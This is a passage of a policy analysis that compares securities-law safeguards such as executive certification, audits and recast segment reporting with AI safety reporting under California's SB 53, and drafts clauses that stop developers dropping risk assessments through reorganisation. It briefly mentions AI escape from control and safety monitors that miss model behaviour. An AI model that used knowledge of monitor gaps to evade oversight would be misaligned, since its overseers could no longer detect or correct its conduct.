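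SB 53 only partly provides this safeguard. A framework must describe the developer's internal governance, and directors receive quarterly reports from the anonymous channel, but nothing requires test results to reach the person who writes the summary for the state. Adding such a duty would cost little compared with testing a model, since the developer mainly needs a log of results and someone to read it. Deciding what to report upwards would be harder, because almost any complaint or odd result could bear on some risk. A nervous company might send its executives so much that they overlook the serious items.

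The SEC's case against SolarWinds shows a limit on how broadly courts will read rules about controls. Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to enter its customers' networks, in an attack that became public in December 2020. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. One claim relied on a law that requires companies to have internal accounting controls. The SEC argued that poor cybersecurity, such as weak passwords, violated this law because the controls are meant to protect a company's assets. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected this argument, holding that the law concerns financial accounting.

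He also dismissed the claim about disclosure controls. SolarWinds had a system for reporting serious incidents to executives, and two incidents that staff rated too low didn't show that the system was deficient. He allowed fraud claims about the company's published security statement to continue, but the SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The SEC can't bring the case again, though it said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

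One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it has two lessons for legislatures. A legislature that wants developers to have controls over safety information has to require them explicitly, because a court may not read that requirement into a law about something else. And a developer with a sensible procedure will probably not be liable under such a requirement when an employee misjudges a dangerous result. Disclosure controls also don't address dangers that nobody has looked for.

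### Certification by executives

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They also state that they have designed controls to ensure that material information about the company and its consolidated subsidiaries reaches them.

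The second statement is needed because the first alone would reward ignorance. An executive who had never heard of First American's software flaw could honestly certify that she knew of no omission, but she would find it harder to certify that the company's controls brought such facts to her.

Section 302 also deals with reorganisations. The executives must indicate whether the company has significantly changed its controls since they last evaluated them, and a company can't weaken the certification by reincorporating abroad. But the statement about information covers only consolidated subsidiaries, so if a technology group funded a research company but kept it out of its consolidated accounts, the group's executives would not have to certify that the research company's information reached them.

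Executives have personal reasons to take certification seriously. If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made selling its shares, in the 12 months after it first published those accounts. Under a separate provision, executives who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements commit a crime and face up to ten years in prison.

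SB 53 doesn't require an executive to sign anything. New York could introduce certification most easily, because its new AI office belongs to a department that already makes companies' top executives and security chiefs sign an annual statement about their compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Executives who are personally liable tend to demand similar signatures from the managers below them. This takes time, but it would be worthwhile for safety information, since each product team's manager would have to ask what the team had found. However, if a company promised almost nothing in its safety framework, an executive could truthfully certify a report with almost nothing in it.

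### Independent audit

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises, sets standards for auditors, inspects them and can punish them.

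The evidence that 404(b) improves accounts is mixed. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct their accounts. Among companies exempt from the outside audit of controls, 73% reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. This fits the idea that audits improve controls, but GAO warns that the results can't be generalised beyond the sample, and exempt companies are smaller and might have weaker controls anyway. 59% is also high for companies whose controls had been checked by auditors. PACCAR, a large listed company, needed this outside audit throughout the years when it reported trucks and parts as one segment.

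GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Ho's *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* reports that Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs a House subcommittee on capital markets, put the cost for a small company at more than $1 million a year. For a developer that has just crossed SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A safety audit may well cost more than a financial one, because few people can do it, but a large frontier developer can afford it.

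Two witnesses at Wagner's hearing in June 2025 raised objections that matter more for AI. Allen (2025) presented evidence that 404(b) may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies, and that these indirect costs may not depend on company size. Most frontier developers are young. Cunningham (2025) argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act too often puts process before performance. This is a serious risk for a safety audit, because checking that a committee met is much easier than judging whether it read a test result correctly.

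The SEC is moving towards fewer audits of controls. It has proposed simplifying its categories of company, which would remove the audit requirement for some, according to KPMG's *The 404(a) opportunity*. In 2020 it exempted some companies with low revenue but valuable shares, such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product. That exemption makes some sense in accounting, because these companies have little revenue to misstate. A similar exemption would be a bad idea for AI, because a laboratory with no revenue can still train a dangerous model.

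*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a developer's safety and security as a whole. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as training processes, governance records and how the company divides its computing power. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could benefit from demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what auditors can't yet do.

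Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers the top two levels infeasible for now. An audit law passed today would therefore catch careless developers more reliably than those determined to hide an assessment.

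The Illinois audit, which starts in 2028, would already give auditors wide access. It differs from the proposal by Brundage and colleagues mainly in what the auditor judges and how long the result holds. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complied with the Act and its own framework, while the proposal would let auditors choose their own measures. An Illinois developer that passed its audit in January and split up its safety team in February could still cite a clean report for most of a year. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, for example that one team reads all the test results, and a finding would lapse when its assumption no longer held. New releases and serious incidents would prompt fresh reviews, and a reorganisation of safety work should too.

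In both finance and AI, the company being audited pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Illinois prohibits audit fees that depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors, and create a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

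### Internal audit

An internal auditor works for the company but reports directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that listed companies and banks routinely have internal auditors, but they found little evidence that AI developers use them to check their governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this. Signatories must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works and reporting the results to the board, but the Code lets each company decide whether that is an internal auditor.

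Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of audit: of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and soon go out of date. Major releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three. Governance audits are cheaper and easier to fit around releases. They also deal most directly with reorganisation, because the auditor would ask who now does the work of a team that no longer exists.

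Internal auditors normally plan their work around risks rather than departments, so a company that dissolved its biosecurity team would still have the risk of biological weapons on its audit plan. This is an advantage over SB 53, under which a subject can drop out of a company's disclosures when the company dissolves the team that studied it.

The comparison is too optimistic about how long governance findings stay valid. OpenAI rearranged teams concerned with safety or its mission at least three times between May 2024 and July 2026, so an annual governance audit of such a company could be out of date within months. Independence is also harder to protect where a founder dominates. An internal auditor reports to the board, so the state does not see the findings unless the law requires the company to share them.

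### Questions from a regulator

SEC staff write to companies asking them to explain their filings, as they did with Alphabet over YouTube. They must review every listed company at least once every three years. The SEC later publishes the letters, so other companies can see what the staff will challenge. These questions are useful after a reorganisation because the company's answers have to be consistent with its budgets, pay arrangements and board papers.

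These reviews cost companies little, but the regulator needs capable staff and someone to check their work. GAO recommended that the SEC require supervisors to check how staff carry out the reviews and document those checks, and the SEC agreed to do so. The SEC had decades of practice and still needed this advice, so a state emergency office that received its first AI summaries in 2026 will need much more help.

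The European AI Office can demand information from a developer, and the Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no express power to ask about the summaries it receives. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can investigate, but his office complained in November that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the Hugging Face attack.

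With that power, the office could compare a company's statements with records the company keeps for other purposes, as the SEC does. For example, testing a model uses computing time, which developers track because it is expensive. A developer that claimed not to have assessed an internal model would have trouble explaining records of thousands of hours of safety tests on it.

### A fixed minimum for AI developers

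Two safeguards in segment reporting still apply after a company reorganises. It must report a few company-wide figures that don't depend on its segments, and it must recast earlier years' figures to match the new segments. No state AI law has an equivalent of either for risk assessments, but both could work.

A fixed minimum could start with a list of every frontier model that a developer's staff use, released or not. For each model, the developer would give the date and result of its latest assessment for each type of catastrophic risk in SB 53's definition (weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and escape from control), or write "not assessed". It would also give a few company-wide totals, such as how many people, including contractors, work mainly on catastrophic risk, and how many can use models without safeguards.

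Safety reports don't have to add up the way accounts do, so under SB 53 an internal model that nobody has assessed doesn't have to appear anywhere. If developers had to list all their models, including internal ones, it would appear as "not assessed", and an official could ask why.

Company-wide accounting figures show revenue by product but not profit, and an AI law should avoid this flaw. Staff numbers have the same flaw, because a company may employ 40 safety researchers and ignore their advice. The results are the most important part of the list but also the most sensitive, so companies should give most of them to the state in confidence.

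### Recasting test results

A developer can make a model look safer by changing the test. Suppose it reports in spring that model A solved 60% of a set of hacking problems, then switches to a harder set and reports in autumn that model B solved 35%. The table shows how both models would score on both sets.

| | Old problems | New problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 85% | 35% |

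SB 53 would allow the developer to publish only the 60% and the 35%, and a reader might conclude that the new model was worse at hacking. Publishing either of the other two figures would correct that mistake.

Recasting in the accounting sense would mean giving model A the new problems. The developer could instead give model B the old ones, much as FASB requires a company that can't recast to report the current year under both its old and new segments. This will often take less work, because the developer has already built the old test. But once models can solve nearly all the old problems, the old test no longer distinguishes between them, and the developer has to give model A the new one.

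Repeating a test when the testing method changes is practical for automated tests, which need only computing time, but works badly for trials with people. A developer that had spent months observing how much a model helped volunteers with laboratory work could hardly be expected to repeat the trial with each change of method. A law could require one result under both the old and new methods for automated tests, and an explanation for everything else.

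### Two clauses against reorganisation

Securities rules often define a duty by function. Rule 13a-15 refers to a company's principal executive and financial officers "or persons performing similar functions", so a company can't avoid it by abolishing a job title. SB 53 takes the same approach to covered employees but allows a developer to give the function to very few people. A clause could prevent this:

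> A large frontier developer must always have a senior officer responsible for assessing each kind of catastrophic risk. Every duty and protection in this Act applies to whoever does the work it describes for the developer or an affiliate, whether as an employee or a contractor, and whatever their title or team. A reorganisation does not reduce any duty under this Act.

The clause's last sentence follows the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on companies that move abroad. The clause would protect a contractor who finds that a model can help make a nerve agent, and safety staff whom a corporate group has moved to a sister company. Companies would object, as they did in 2025, that protecting more people endangers trade secrets. They could also appoint an officer with no real power, so the clause needs something like the Illinois audit, which checks whether senior staff have enough authority.

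A second clause would tell the state when a reorganisation changes what it receives:

> A large frontier developer shall notify the state within 30 days if a change to its teams, reporting lines, internal documents or legal entities leads it to stop an assessment, conduct one less often, or omit from a report a subject that the previous report covered. The notice shall name the officer now responsible for the subject. Where practicable, the next report shall give the information in both its old and new forms.

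This extends SB 53's existing requirement for material changes to a framework so that it also covers teams. It also resembles paragraph (d) of Rule 13a-15, which requires management to evaluate each quarter any change that has materially affected the company's controls over financial reporting. The developer's motive doesn't matter, and the developer could move staff freely as long as its reports stayed the same.

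When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, the public had only the newspaper's account and the company's denial. Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to notify the state if the change had ended or reduced any assessment. If it had wrongly decided that no notice was needed, it would have faced legal risk.

The phrase "leads it to" is weak because a company could say that it dropped a test for being out of date and that the reorganisation a month earlier was a coincidence. A stricter version would require notice whenever a report omits something that the last one covered, whatever the reason. That would produce more notices but be much easier to enforce.

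The table compares what the two clauses and the fixed minimum would achieve against ways of reporting less.

| What the developer does | Function clause | Notice clause | Fixed minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes a test from its framework | No effect | The state learns what the developer has dropped | Shows "not assessed" if there was no other test for that risk |
| Spreads safety staff across product teams | They keep their protection, and an officer stays responsible for each risk | Applies if assessments stop or become rarer | Shows which models nobody has assessed |
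| Replaces safety staff with contractors | The contractors gain protection | Applies only if the reports change | Staff totals still include them |
| Never assesses a new internal model | An officer is responsible for the omission | No effect, because nothing has changed | Shows the model as "not assessed" |
| Stops being "large" after its rich owner sells most of its shares | No effect | Perhaps one last notice | No effect |

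None of these safeguards helps in the last case, because a company that is no longer "large" no longer has the duties. Only a different threshold, such as one based on research spending, would address that case.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Financial results share a common unit, money, so an accountant can add a loss on home tests to a profit on scanners, and an auditor can decide that errors below a certain number of dollars don't matter. Safety results have no common unit, so nobody can add a model's score on a biology test to the share of bad behaviour that its monitors miss. The list of models can show that an assessment is missing, but there would be no total to show that an assessment had understated the danger.

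Financial auditors can check many figures with outsiders. A bank can confirm how much cash a company has, and a customer can confirm how much it owes the company. For an unreleased AI model, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, so an auditor has to trust the developer's records or run new tests.

Financial auditors also have a settled standard. The PCAOB adopted its first standard for audits of controls in 2004 and replaced it in 2007, partly to remove unnecessary procedures, according to GAO. This is somewhat encouraging for AI because it shows that a legislature can require audits before the method is mature. But the PCAOB could build on generations of accounting practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

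Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* suggests that an industry-funded body supervised by the government could write the audit rules, as similar bodies do for stockbrokers. Safety researchers on loan from the developers would help draft them. This would bring in expertise that governments can't easily afford, but it would also give developers influence over the rules for their own audits. The article responds that developers already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least be more open.

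Investors help enforce securities law by suing. If a company's misleading statement inflated its share price, people who bought shares can sue for their losses and combine many small claims into one large case. But the Supreme Court held in 2024 that they can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence. The public is in a much weaker position under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a missing or misleading safety report, and someone who faces a higher risk of disaster has no loss to claim.

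People injured by a model may be able to sue its developer for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards could help them, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable and not only what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though few tugboats had one. A developer that had skipped a well-known safety test might lose on similar grounds. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the damages from a disaster on the scale SB 53 addresses could exceed what any company can pay.

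Finally, safety information can be riskier to publish than financial information. An investor can't do much harm with a company's profit margin, but someone who learns which dangerous requests a model will answer, or which behaviour its monitors miss, might misuse that knowledge. The most informative parts of a fixed minimum or a recast test result may therefore have to stay confidential. Financial reporting relies on thousands of analysts to notice when a figure disappears, but for much safety information only a few officials and auditors would be able to do so.
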